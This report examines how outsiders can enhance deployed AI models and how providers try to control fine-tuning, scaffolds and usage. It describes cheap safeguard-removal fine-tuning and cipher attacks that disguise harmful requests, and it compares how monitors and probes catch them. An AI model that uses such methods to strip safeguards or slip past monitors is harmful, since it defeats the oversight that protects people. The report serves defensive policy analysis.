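# Preventing dangerous post-training enhancements to deployed AI models: the options and their limits

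## What are post-training enhancements, and who can apply them?

A post-training enhancement is a technique that makes an AI model more capable at some task after its main training has ended. Examples include teaching a chatbot to use a web browser and prompting it to reason step by step before it answers. Most of these techniques cost very little compared with the original training, so people other than the developer can use them, including on models already in public use. After a developer has tested a model, judged it safe and released it, someone else may make it more capable or remove the safeguards that made it refuse harmful requests.

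Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed these techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and estimated their gains and costs. The policy questions they list for future work include how to prevent people from applying dangerous enhancements to models. They only begin to answer this question, suggesting that developers could monitor how customers use a hosted model and keep a safety buffer, a margin that triggers protective measures before a model reaches the capability level regarded as dangerous.

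### How a model reaches its users

A large language model takes in text and produces text based on its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Developers set the weights through pretraining, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text (a token) in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Common estimates are that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and around $50 million in computing costs, which few organisations can afford.

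A model fresh from pretraining is hard to use because it continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that required the model to act over many steps, such as fixing a broken server. The raw pretrained version succeeded on about 5% of them and the June 2023 release on about 30%, with nearly the same simple software around both. METR found this gain comparable to the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. So a developer's own fine-tuning before release already counts as an enhancement, but the difficulty starts when others enhance the model.

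A model is deployed when outsiders start to use it, which happens in two main ways. Users of a hosted model can only send queries to its provider's servers and receive outputs, while the weights stay with the provider. Some providers also sell a fine-tuning API, a service that lets customers train the model on their own data without receiving the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Publication is permanent in practice, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the resulting spread of risk as irreversible.

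### The five types

Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and data.

Tool enhancements teach a model to use other software. For WebGPT, OpenAI researchers recorded people answering questions with a web browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,200 of these demonstrations. Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model. A user can put a few solved examples before the question, or ask for a "chain of thought", in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Neither technique needs training, but both increase the computation for each answer. Solved examples lengthen the prompt, which multiplied the computation by between 5 and 50 in three cases that Davidson and colleagues examined. A chain of thought lengthens the answer, which can multiply the computation by up to ten.

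A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. AutoGPT, an early scaffold, has GPT-4 break a goal into sub-tasks, rank them, store them and work through them in a loop. A later scaffold, LATS, explores several lines of action as a tree and drops the branches that look poor. GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming benchmark, but used roughly 80 times the usual computation per problem.

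Choosing among solutions means generating many answers and submitting one. The simplest method is to submit the most common answer. A more complex method trains a second copy of the model as a "verifier" that rates each answer. With 100 answers and a verifier, a model with 6 billion weights beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion on mathematical word problems.

The last type, data, covers better material for fine-tuning. Google researchers fine-tuned Minerva on a large set of scientific papers, keeping the mathematical notation intact when they cleaned the text, and the model improved sharply at mathematics. Microsoft's Orca learned from detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is an example of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation can't improve the strongest existing model, since there is no better model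 for it to learn from, but it can bring a small model much closer to the strongest one.

The types overlap, and most agents combine several. For control, it matters more whether a technique changes the model's weights. Prompting and scaffolds never do, but adding tools sometimes does. The WebGPT team fine-tuned its model, while METR's later agents called tools through a feature that OpenAI had already built into the hosted model.

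### Measuring the gain

A five-point rise on a mathematics test and a five-point rise on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert every improvement into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match the enhancement's improvement. Take a model trained with computation C and measure its score. Apply the enhancement and measure the new, higher score. Then estimate C′, the training computation that an unenhanced model would need to reach that higher score. The gain is

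C′ / C

Toolformer is a model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar.

1. Toolformer started from GPT-J, an open model of about 6 billion weights, whose pretraining took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. This is C.
2. Fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in all. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP. Divided by C it is about 0.07%, which the paper rounds to 0.1%.
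3. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer outscored GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train.
4. An unenhanced model would then need more than GPT-3's computation to match it, so C′ is above 3.1 × 10²³ and C′ / C is above 20.

The result is a lower bound because Toolformer outperformed GPT-3, and nobody measured how much larger a model it could have outperformed. It also applies only to those benchmarks. The same method gives a gain above 7 on general question answering, while Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it had access to a translator.

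| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Computation per answer, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | none to above 20 | about 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT (tools) | above 13 | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Chain of thought (prompting) | above 9 on several benchmarks | none | 10 |
| LATS (scaffold) | above 10 in programming | none | about 80 |
| Verifier (choosing among solutions) | above 26 in mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 |
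| Minerva (data) | about 5 in science; above 67 in mathematics | about 10% | 1 |
| Orca (data, by distillation) | about 10 | about 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the study, puts the typical gain between 5 and 30 in its web summary, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a $50 million training run, 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. A private individual could afford $5,000, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a system built to detect large training runs would miss fine-tuning jobs this small.

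### How far to trust the numbers

The paper uses scores from other papers, not new experiments, and it reports low confidence in any single estimate but more in the general picture. The Toolformer estimate is one of the weaker ones. Of the 13 estimates, only those for Toolformer and Orca compare models from different families, so Toolformer's figure of 20 mixes the effect of the tools with every other difference between GPT-J and GPT-3.

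The chain-of-thought estimate has a different problem. The original gain of about 9 came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. That made it a weak baseline and inflated the gain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a newer set of models, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which makes the ratio meaningless. Part of the drop arose because the newer benchmarks involved less mathematics, where chain of thought helps most. Still, a fall from 9 to about 1.5 is a good reason not to rely on any one row of the table.

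The ratio is also unreliable when extra training computation does little to improve a benchmark score, because C′ then becomes very large even if the enhancement is modest. One fitted curve for Minerva with majority voting implied a gain of 1,200,000, and the paper describes some of its estimates from that method as implausibly high. It gives no figure for many scaffolds, because a bare language model can't browse the web or run code, however large it is. Researchers who publish a technique also have some incentive to pick benchmarks it does well on.

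A technique may also help a large model more than a small one, so a single number can't express its benefit at every scale. For improvements in training methods, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the number with a function f of training compute C. A better method needs C / f(C) to match what the old one did with C, and f can grow or shrink as C rises.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques aimed at the same task gives a much smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would suggest, though they had too few studies of combinations to check. If gains did multiply, chain of thought at 9 and a verifier at 26 would together give 234. The highest gains in their survey still came from combinations, such as one above 200 for WebGPT when it also picked the best of several answers. They leave open whether the total gain has a ceiling, which matters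 a good deal to anyone judging how dangerous a model might become after release.

### Measurements since 2023

The survey covers models up to GPT-4. Developers have since built many of the techniques it describes into their own training, which changes what outsiders can still add.

The best evidence on that comes from METR's 2024 experiment. After measuring the 26-point jump from OpenAI's own fine-tuning, METR spent considerable effort on better tools, better prompts and a trained model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose from about 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's abilities dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned it competently for this kind of work. But the tasks were not especially dangerous, and there may be more room for improvement in fields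 that a developer never worked on. METR also had access only to OpenAI's fine-tuning API, and thought that full access to the weights might allow substantially larger gains.

Reasoning models are the largest later addition. Developers train these models to work through long chains of thought, partly by rewarding correct results. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a test of graduate-level science. Estimates for several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models ranged from 1 to 100 times, centred on about 10, while the extra training probably used less than 20% more computation. Epoch AI attaches heavy caveats to these estimates because it had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, and in Anthropic's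 case about half the gain seemed to come from letting the model think for longer when answering.

Figures for yearly progress are harder to use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements triple efficiency each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, a 16- to 60-fold gain each year, but it compares the most efficient models of successive years. Its figure therefore includes better pretraining, which nobody can add to a model that has already been released. The general trend is less in doubt. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an international panel of scientists found in early 2026 that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training.

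### Three dangers

Enhancements can raise the risk from a model in three ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

The first is a general gain in capability. A better scaffold improves planning and error correction on any task, harmful or not. Davidson and colleagues cite an agent that researched a person online and drafted a phishing email tailored to them, though with several critical mistakes. A provider would find this danger hard to police because ordinary customers pay for the same improvement.

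A narrow gain in a dangerous field is easier to recognise. One team connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots, and the combined system synthesised several chemical substances. In computer security, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* how far an attacker could improve an open-weight model with eight hours on a single high-end processor and no outside help. The score on a set of hacking exercises rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point. They argue that hacking suits such self-improvement because success is usually obvious, which gives the system clear feedback. The test set held only 36 exercises, all from a competition for high-school students, so the result shows how little computing power improvement can take but is much weaker evidence about real attacks.

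Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It still fell short of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. The fine-tuned model may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models. These results are somewhat reassuring, especially since the researchers had far more resources than most people who would misuse the model. But OpenAI was assessing its own release using the techniques of 2025, and people can apply later techniques to the published weights.

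The third danger is safeguard removal, which means modifying a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Davidson and colleagues don't discuss it. The model learns nothing new, so its compute-equivalent gain may be zero, but users can now access dangerous abilities that the safeguards had blocked. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, review studies in which researchers undid a model's safety training at low cost and kept most of its capability. One group did this covertly to GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Another found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, and cites evidence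 that the gap widens as models get larger.

### Who can do what

Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies someone else's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other means, though "downstream modifier" is a plainer term. There are many downstream modifiers. The hosting site Hugging Face held over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of which appeared to be altered versions of existing ones. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modifications, grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Most modifiers have ordinary commercial or scientific aims. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is difficult to prove that the modification caused the harm.

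What these people can do depends on their access. A customer of a hosted model can send queries and keep the outputs, and may be able to buy fine-tuning, but only by methods the provider offers. METR, for example, could fine-tune GPT-4 on examples but not with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The provider can also monitor customers and close their accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs their own computing hardware but faces neither limit, and the developer has little or no control over what they do. A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model is in the same position as a downloader, but has a model that its developer may have judged too dangerous to publish.

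Unlike other enhancements, distillation improves a different model and leaves the deployed one unchanged. It requires only a second model to train and the deployed model's outputs, which may have been passed along by several people.

| Technique | Access it requires | Developer | Customer of a hosted model | Downloader of an open-weight model | Thief of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Queries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
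| Tools and scaffolds around an unchanged model | Queries | Yes | Yes, while the provider allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing among many solutions | Queries, in large numbers | Yes | Yes, at the provider's prices and limits | Yes, on own hardware | Yes, on own hardware |
| Distillation into another model | Outputs, and a second model to train | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning for new or stronger skills | A training service or the weights | Yes | Only if the provider sells fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
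| Safeguard removal by fine-tuning | A training service or the weights | Yes | Sometimes, if the provider's checks fail | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods or structural changes that no service offers | The weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

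## How can a provider control fine-tuning of a model it hosts?

A provider that sells fine-tuning runs the training on its own machines and serves the resulting model, so it can refuse a job, alter the training, test the result or switch the model off. The hard part is telling harmful jobs from ordinary ones at scale. OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning service, initially for GPT-3.5, in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models, too many for staff to inspect by hand.

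### From upload to finished model

The default method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. In the procedure OpenAI describes in *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer writes a file of prompts, each paired with the response the model should give, then uploads it, picks a base model and starts the job. Ten examples are enough to run a job, and OpenAI sees improvements with 50 to 100 examples. Training takes minutes or hours. The customer then gets a name for the new model and uses it to send queries, as with any other OpenAI model.

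Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the fixed answers with a grader, a program that scores the model's responses. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the platform samples several responses to each prompt in the dataset, has the grader score each one, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The method strengthens abilities that the model already shows occasionally. It can't teach a task at which the model always fails, because there is no success to reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies the answers, so the data can contain material the model has never produced.

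In a supervised fine-tuning job, the provider can check the training data to see what the model is being taught. In a reinforcement fine-tuning job, it also has to check the grader, which determines much of what the model learns, because harmless-looking prompts reveal little about what the customer is rewarding.

### Choosing the models and the customers

A provider can limit the damage from mistakes in its later checks by not offering its best models for fine-tuning. OpenAI lists three sizes of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning and offers reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. All four models date from April 2025, and OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 models to customers who are leaving GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't present this as a safety measure, but someone who got past all of its checks could modify only a model well behind its newest.

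The usual checks on customers are a weaker control. Microsoft requires a subscription to Azure, its cloud platform, which anyone can create for free. The provider can bill or ban the account holder, but learns little about what that person intends. Price doesn't keep attackers out either. In a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), researchers reported that they had undone the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service for less than $0.20. A stricter provider could sell fine-tuning only to organisations whose identity and purpose it has verified, as some providers already do for access to cyber and biology capabilities.

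### Screening the data

OpenAI automatically screens both the training file and the test file when the customer starts the job, not at upload. A file that has passed can be reused without delay. According to Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, OpenAI rejects a dataset that contains too many examples that violate its usage policies, or one intended to produce outputs that violate them.

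Microsoft's documentation from early 2025 describes a similar check for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. If the data exceeds a set severity level, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job. The message helps customers fix their files, but it also gives anyone trying to evade the filter some idea of what it detected.

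Screening fine-tuning data for harmful text cannot catch harmless data that accidentally weakens a model's refusals, because that data contains no harmful text.

Customers also complain about false alarms. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer said the service had rejected a clean file as unsafe. Another complained that OpenAI may accept a dataset and then block the same one a month later. Customers have reason to call their own data clean, so these posts don't measure how often the screen is wrong. They do suggest that a stricter screen could drive customers away, since a company that has paid people to prepare data may not come back after an unexplained rejection.

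### Changing the training

Because the provider runs the training, it can also change how the model learns. One option is to mix the customer's examples with examples of the model refusing harmful requests. The training then, in effect, minimises

L(customer) + λ · L(safety)

where each L measures the model's error on one set of examples and λ sets how much the safety examples count. A larger λ should protect the refusals better, but may leave the model worse at the customer's task. This approach suits accidental damage, since an honest customer has no reason to work against it.

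The provider also decides which weights can move, and by how much. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the model stores weights in a large matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

W + BA

A matrix of 8,000 by 8,000 has 64 million entries. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they have 128,000 entries, or 0.2% as many. Microsoft chose LoRA because it is faster and cheaper. Researchers have also used it to produce harmful models, including those in the defence study below, so it should not be counted as a safeguard.

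### Testing the finished model

Microsoft tests each fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. Data screening can't catch this, but testing can, because the model will answer requests it should refuse.

OpenAI also runs such tests, judging by complaints about them. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a version of GPT-4.1 mini trained on requests for data analysis. The customer then repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed tests that the earlier one had passed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again. A single anecdote can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a job that passed once may fail when repeated.

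The provider has to test more than one model per fine-tuning job. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each full pass through the data and lets customers use the last three, so testing only the final copy would miss the others. Customers can also fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. Small changes that each look acceptable could then add up, which is a reason to compare each new model with the original as well as with its predecessor.

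A more serious limit is that an attacker can train a model to refuse harmful requests in plain language and answer them only when they are disguised. The model would seem safe to a tester who asks in plain language. To catch it, the provider has to watch how the customer uses it.

### Monitoring in use: the 2025 defence study

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), by a group that included Anthropic researchers, compares ways to control fine-tuning of a hosted model. The researchers built a benchmark, CIFR, from harmless and harmful fine-tuning jobs. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B on each dataset, using this open-weight Meta model as a stand-in for a hosted one. The harmless jobs covered general questions, protein research and distillation from stronger models. The harmful ones taught the model to answer dangerous requests written in one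 of seven ciphers, so that an ordinary filter would not flag the request or the answer.

They compared four monitors:

- OpenAI's moderation filter, a small model that scores text for harmful content.
- A separate Claude model, which the customer hasn't touched, with instructions to look for harm and for coded messages.
- The fine-tuned model itself, with instructions to judge its own input. It understands the cipher, but the attacker has trained it and could have trained it to lie.
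- A linear probe, which reads the fine-tuned model's internal state.

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a probe to turn a weighted sum of the layer 32 activations at a prompt's last token into a score between 0 and 1. A provider can block any prompt that scores above one threshold and send those in a band below it for review. The researchers trained a single probe on activations from many fine-tuned models, which pushed it towards signs of harm that the models shared. They excluded three of the seven ciphers from its training, including one from an unfamiliar family.

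| Monitor | Accuracy on the four ciphers used to train the probe | Accuracy on the three other ciphers | Accuracy on harmless jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation filter | 0% | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |
| Separate Claude model | 45.8–100% | 80.7–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 87.4–99.9% | 88.5–99.7% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Linear probe | 100% | 96.8–99.5% | 99.6–100% |

Each range runs from the worst dataset to the best. For the ciphers, accuracy is the share of harmful requests that the monitor detected. The moderation filter was useless against the ciphers, so a provider that relies on such a filter alone would be vulnerable to them. The Claude model detected every request in five of the seven ciphers but missed more than half in another, so a provider that tested it only on those five would have wrongly concluded that it detects every request.

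The probe did best overall. Its detection rate averaged 99.4% across all seven ciphers, though it was 96.8% on one cipher the probe wasn't trained on. The probe also adds very little computation.

The probe's false-alarm rate is harder to determine. The researchers call it "low to moderate", and at any given detection rate the probe raised fewer false alarms than the other monitors. The last column of the table doesn't directly give a false-alarm rate, because the researchers tested the harmless models on plainly harmful requests as well as ordinary ones. The exact rate matters a great deal. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. A provider could review that many, but it couldn't reasonably ban every customer with a flagged request.

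The researchers didn't test the probe against attackers who know about it and adapt, so these detection rates are best read as an upper range. When trained only on plain text, the probe was poor at detecting harm in unfamiliar ciphers, but adding a single family of ciphers to its training data improved it dramatically. A provider can get good protection against new versions of a known trick this way, but has less reason to expect protection against a different kind of trick.

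The cipher attacks were also more effective on larger models. The smaller Llama models reasoned too poorly in cipher to be of much use to an attacker. If that trend holds, the problem will get worse as hosted models improve. The researchers say it remains to be seen whether it holds for stronger models and harder tasks.

### Why a provider has to look at the whole job

Davies and colleagues found that, more generally, checks that judge each training example or conversation separately can't reliably prevent misuse, because every item in a harmful job can be harmless on its own. Better filters of the same kind don't solve this, because the evidence lies in how the items relate to each other.

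That favours two other kinds of check. The provider can examine the job as a whole, comparing the examples with each other, with the customer's earlier jobs and with the customer's later queries. This may reveal an odd pattern across a thousand examples even when no single example is odd. The provider can also examine the finished model, whose behaviour reflects the combined effect of everything in the training file. A probe is promising here because it uses the model's internal computations and doesn't depend on the text looking suspicious, but the CIFR researchers hadn't trained theirs against these more general attacks and left that test to later work.

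Neither check is easy. Davies and colleagues caution that training sets can be very large and that an attacker's queries may be mixed in with many unrelated ones. Broader monitoring also means storing and comparing more of what customers submit, and companies often fine-tune on data they consider confidential. The argument for looking at the whole job is sound, but it is mostly about where the evidence must be and doesn't show how often a provider would find it.

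### Withdrawing a model

As a last resort, the provider can stop serving the fine-tuned model, which a developer who has published the weights cannot do. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it may act faster for safety or compliance reasons. Fine-tuned versions are normally retired along with the model they came from. Withdrawal can't take back information the model has already given its user, so its value depends on how quickly the provider notices a problem.

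### How OpenAI is closing its service

In 2026 OpenAI went further and began to withdraw fine-tuning itself. OpenAI set out three steps:

1. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one.
2. From 2 July 2026, the same applied to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
3. From 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers can't create new jobs either.

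Existing fine-tuned models stay available until OpenAI retires their base models, which for most of them will be soon. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, with their fine-tuned versions, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and later set 14 January 2027 as the date for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have it for eight days, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer, as it sometimes does.

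OpenAI says it is closing self-serve fine-tuning because customers need it less. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses require fine-tuning. OpenAI didn't cite safety in the passages that Sawers quotes or in its published timeline. In the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer guessed that OpenAI might want to save money. The closure reduces what outsiders can do to OpenAI's models, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI considered its safeguards inadequate.

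### What other providers still offer

The other large providers haven't followed. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still sold managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models to business customers through Vertex AI, its cloud platform. Customers could fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent service.

Microsoft has let current customers continue fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, according to a Microsoft employee's post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). The employee wrote that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through versions they had trained. Two companies can thus host the same model and close it to fine-tuning at different times.

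Amazon also offers fine-tuning for models it didn't build. In *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced reinforcement fine-tuning for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and for Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers can write their own grading code and use the fine-tuned model as soon as training ends. AWS described no screening or safety test, though a short product notice could easily leave one out.

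| Provider | What customers can train | Rules and checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, until their shutdown dates | Active existing customers only; no data that violates usage policies; tests of finished models |
| Google | Gemini, through Vertex AI | No use for illegal activity |
| Microsoft | Models including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for current customers | No data above a set severity for hate, violence or self-harm; tests before deployment |
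| Amazon | gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B by reinforcement; Claude | Customers set the grading rule; the finished model runs on Bedrock |
| Anthropic | Claude, through Amazon Bedrock | No use for illegal activity |

The companies' general usage policies, as Davies and colleagues summarise them, ban illegal activity in every use of the models. These bans give a provider grounds to close an account but don't help it detect violations.

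### Does closing a service prevent enhancement or move it?

After 6 January 2027, customers can't use OpenAI's self-serve platform to train new versions of its hosted models. They can still fine-tune through many other services, including Amazon Bedrock, Thinking Machines' Tinker and cloud companies such as Crusoe. Most of these alternatives start from open-weight models. A customer who switches from GPT-4.1 to gpt-oss-20b on Bedrock is still fine-tuning an OpenAI model, but is subject to Amazon's checks instead of OpenAI's.

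A provider's control over a fine-tuned model depends on who holds the finished weights. Bedrock serves the tuned model through its own interface, so Amazon can monitor queries and cut off a customer, but that customer can still download the original open-weight model and start again elsewhere. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), Crusoe's customers choose an open-weight model, upload data and start a job in a few clicks, and can then download the resulting weights and run them anywhere. After that, Crusoe can't monitor or withdraw the model, so any safeguard has to work before the download.

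For a determined attacker, then, OpenAI's closure removes only the advantage that its trainable models had over open-weight ones. That advantage was probably modest by 2026, because the models on offer dated from April 2025, but it may not have been zero. In the 2025 tests described earlier, OpenAI's researchers couldn't bring a fine-tuned gpt-oss up to the level of o3. Crusoe claims that open models have "crossed the quality threshold", but it charges for training them and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

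Checks are still worth having at services that fine-tune open-weight models. Someone with the hardware and skill can avoid them by training a downloaded model at home, but these services sell to people who lack one or the other. AWS, for example, advertises that its customers don't need deep expertise in machine learning. Screening could stop some of the least capable attackers, and testing the fine-tuned models could warn honest customers that they had accidentally damaged a safeguard.

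Many of OpenAI's former fine-tuning customers may not move to another training service. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI systems, as saying that a small elite now trains models more than ever, while everyone else has turned to the prompts, tools and tests around the model. Arize and Tessl, which published Sawers's article, both sell products for that kind of work and so have an interest in the claim, but OpenAI's email also suggests this shift. A customer who stops training GPT-4.1 and builds a scaffold around a GPT-6 model will probably end up with a more capable system, and the provider will have no training file to screen.

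## How can a provider limit tools, scaffolds and extra computation?

A scaffold runs on the customer's own computer and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the provider receives only a series of ordinary requests. The scaffold sends the provider some text, acts on the reply, for example by running a program or saving a note, and then sends the next request. An invoice assistant and an agent built to break into computer systems both send such requests through the same interface. The provider can't see the software that wrote the requests, so it has to rely on what they contain and who sends them.

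### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, covers the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra's best score with the same weights was 62.7% in one scaffold, or harness, and 99.9% in another.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of OpenAI's service. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. The other, compaction, summarises the earlier part of a conversation that has grown too long.

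OpenAI had already measured the effect of these features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so at each turn Sol had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

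ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
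| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores both describe Astra at its release, so the difference between them isn't progress over time. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison without the caveat. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

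ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness shows what the model can really do. ARC Prize wants a neutral interface so that it can compare companies, and it believes a future general intelligence should manage without special features. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. If OpenAI is right, part of the 37-point gap exists because the Standard harness holds the model back, not because the other harness enhances it. For a provider worried about misuse, the practical result is much the same, because a customer can still get a far more capable system from unchanged weights by changing how the surrounding software handles memory.

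### Limits on volume and reasoning

Every large provider already caps how much a customer can send. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of controls that operate while a model is in use, lists the published limits as of May 2026. Anthropic's first tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its fourth allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. OpenAI's customers reach higher tiers by spending more, and $1,000 is enough for the top tier.

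Many enhancements need less usage than these caps allow. For example, generating 100 answers to a 300-token question and submitting the best takes 100 requests and 30,000 input tokens, which a first-tier customer can send in two minutes (ignoring any limit on output). A cap does much more to slow an operation against thousands of targets than to weaken one well-built agent. Customers can also avoid part of a cap by spreading requests over several accounts.

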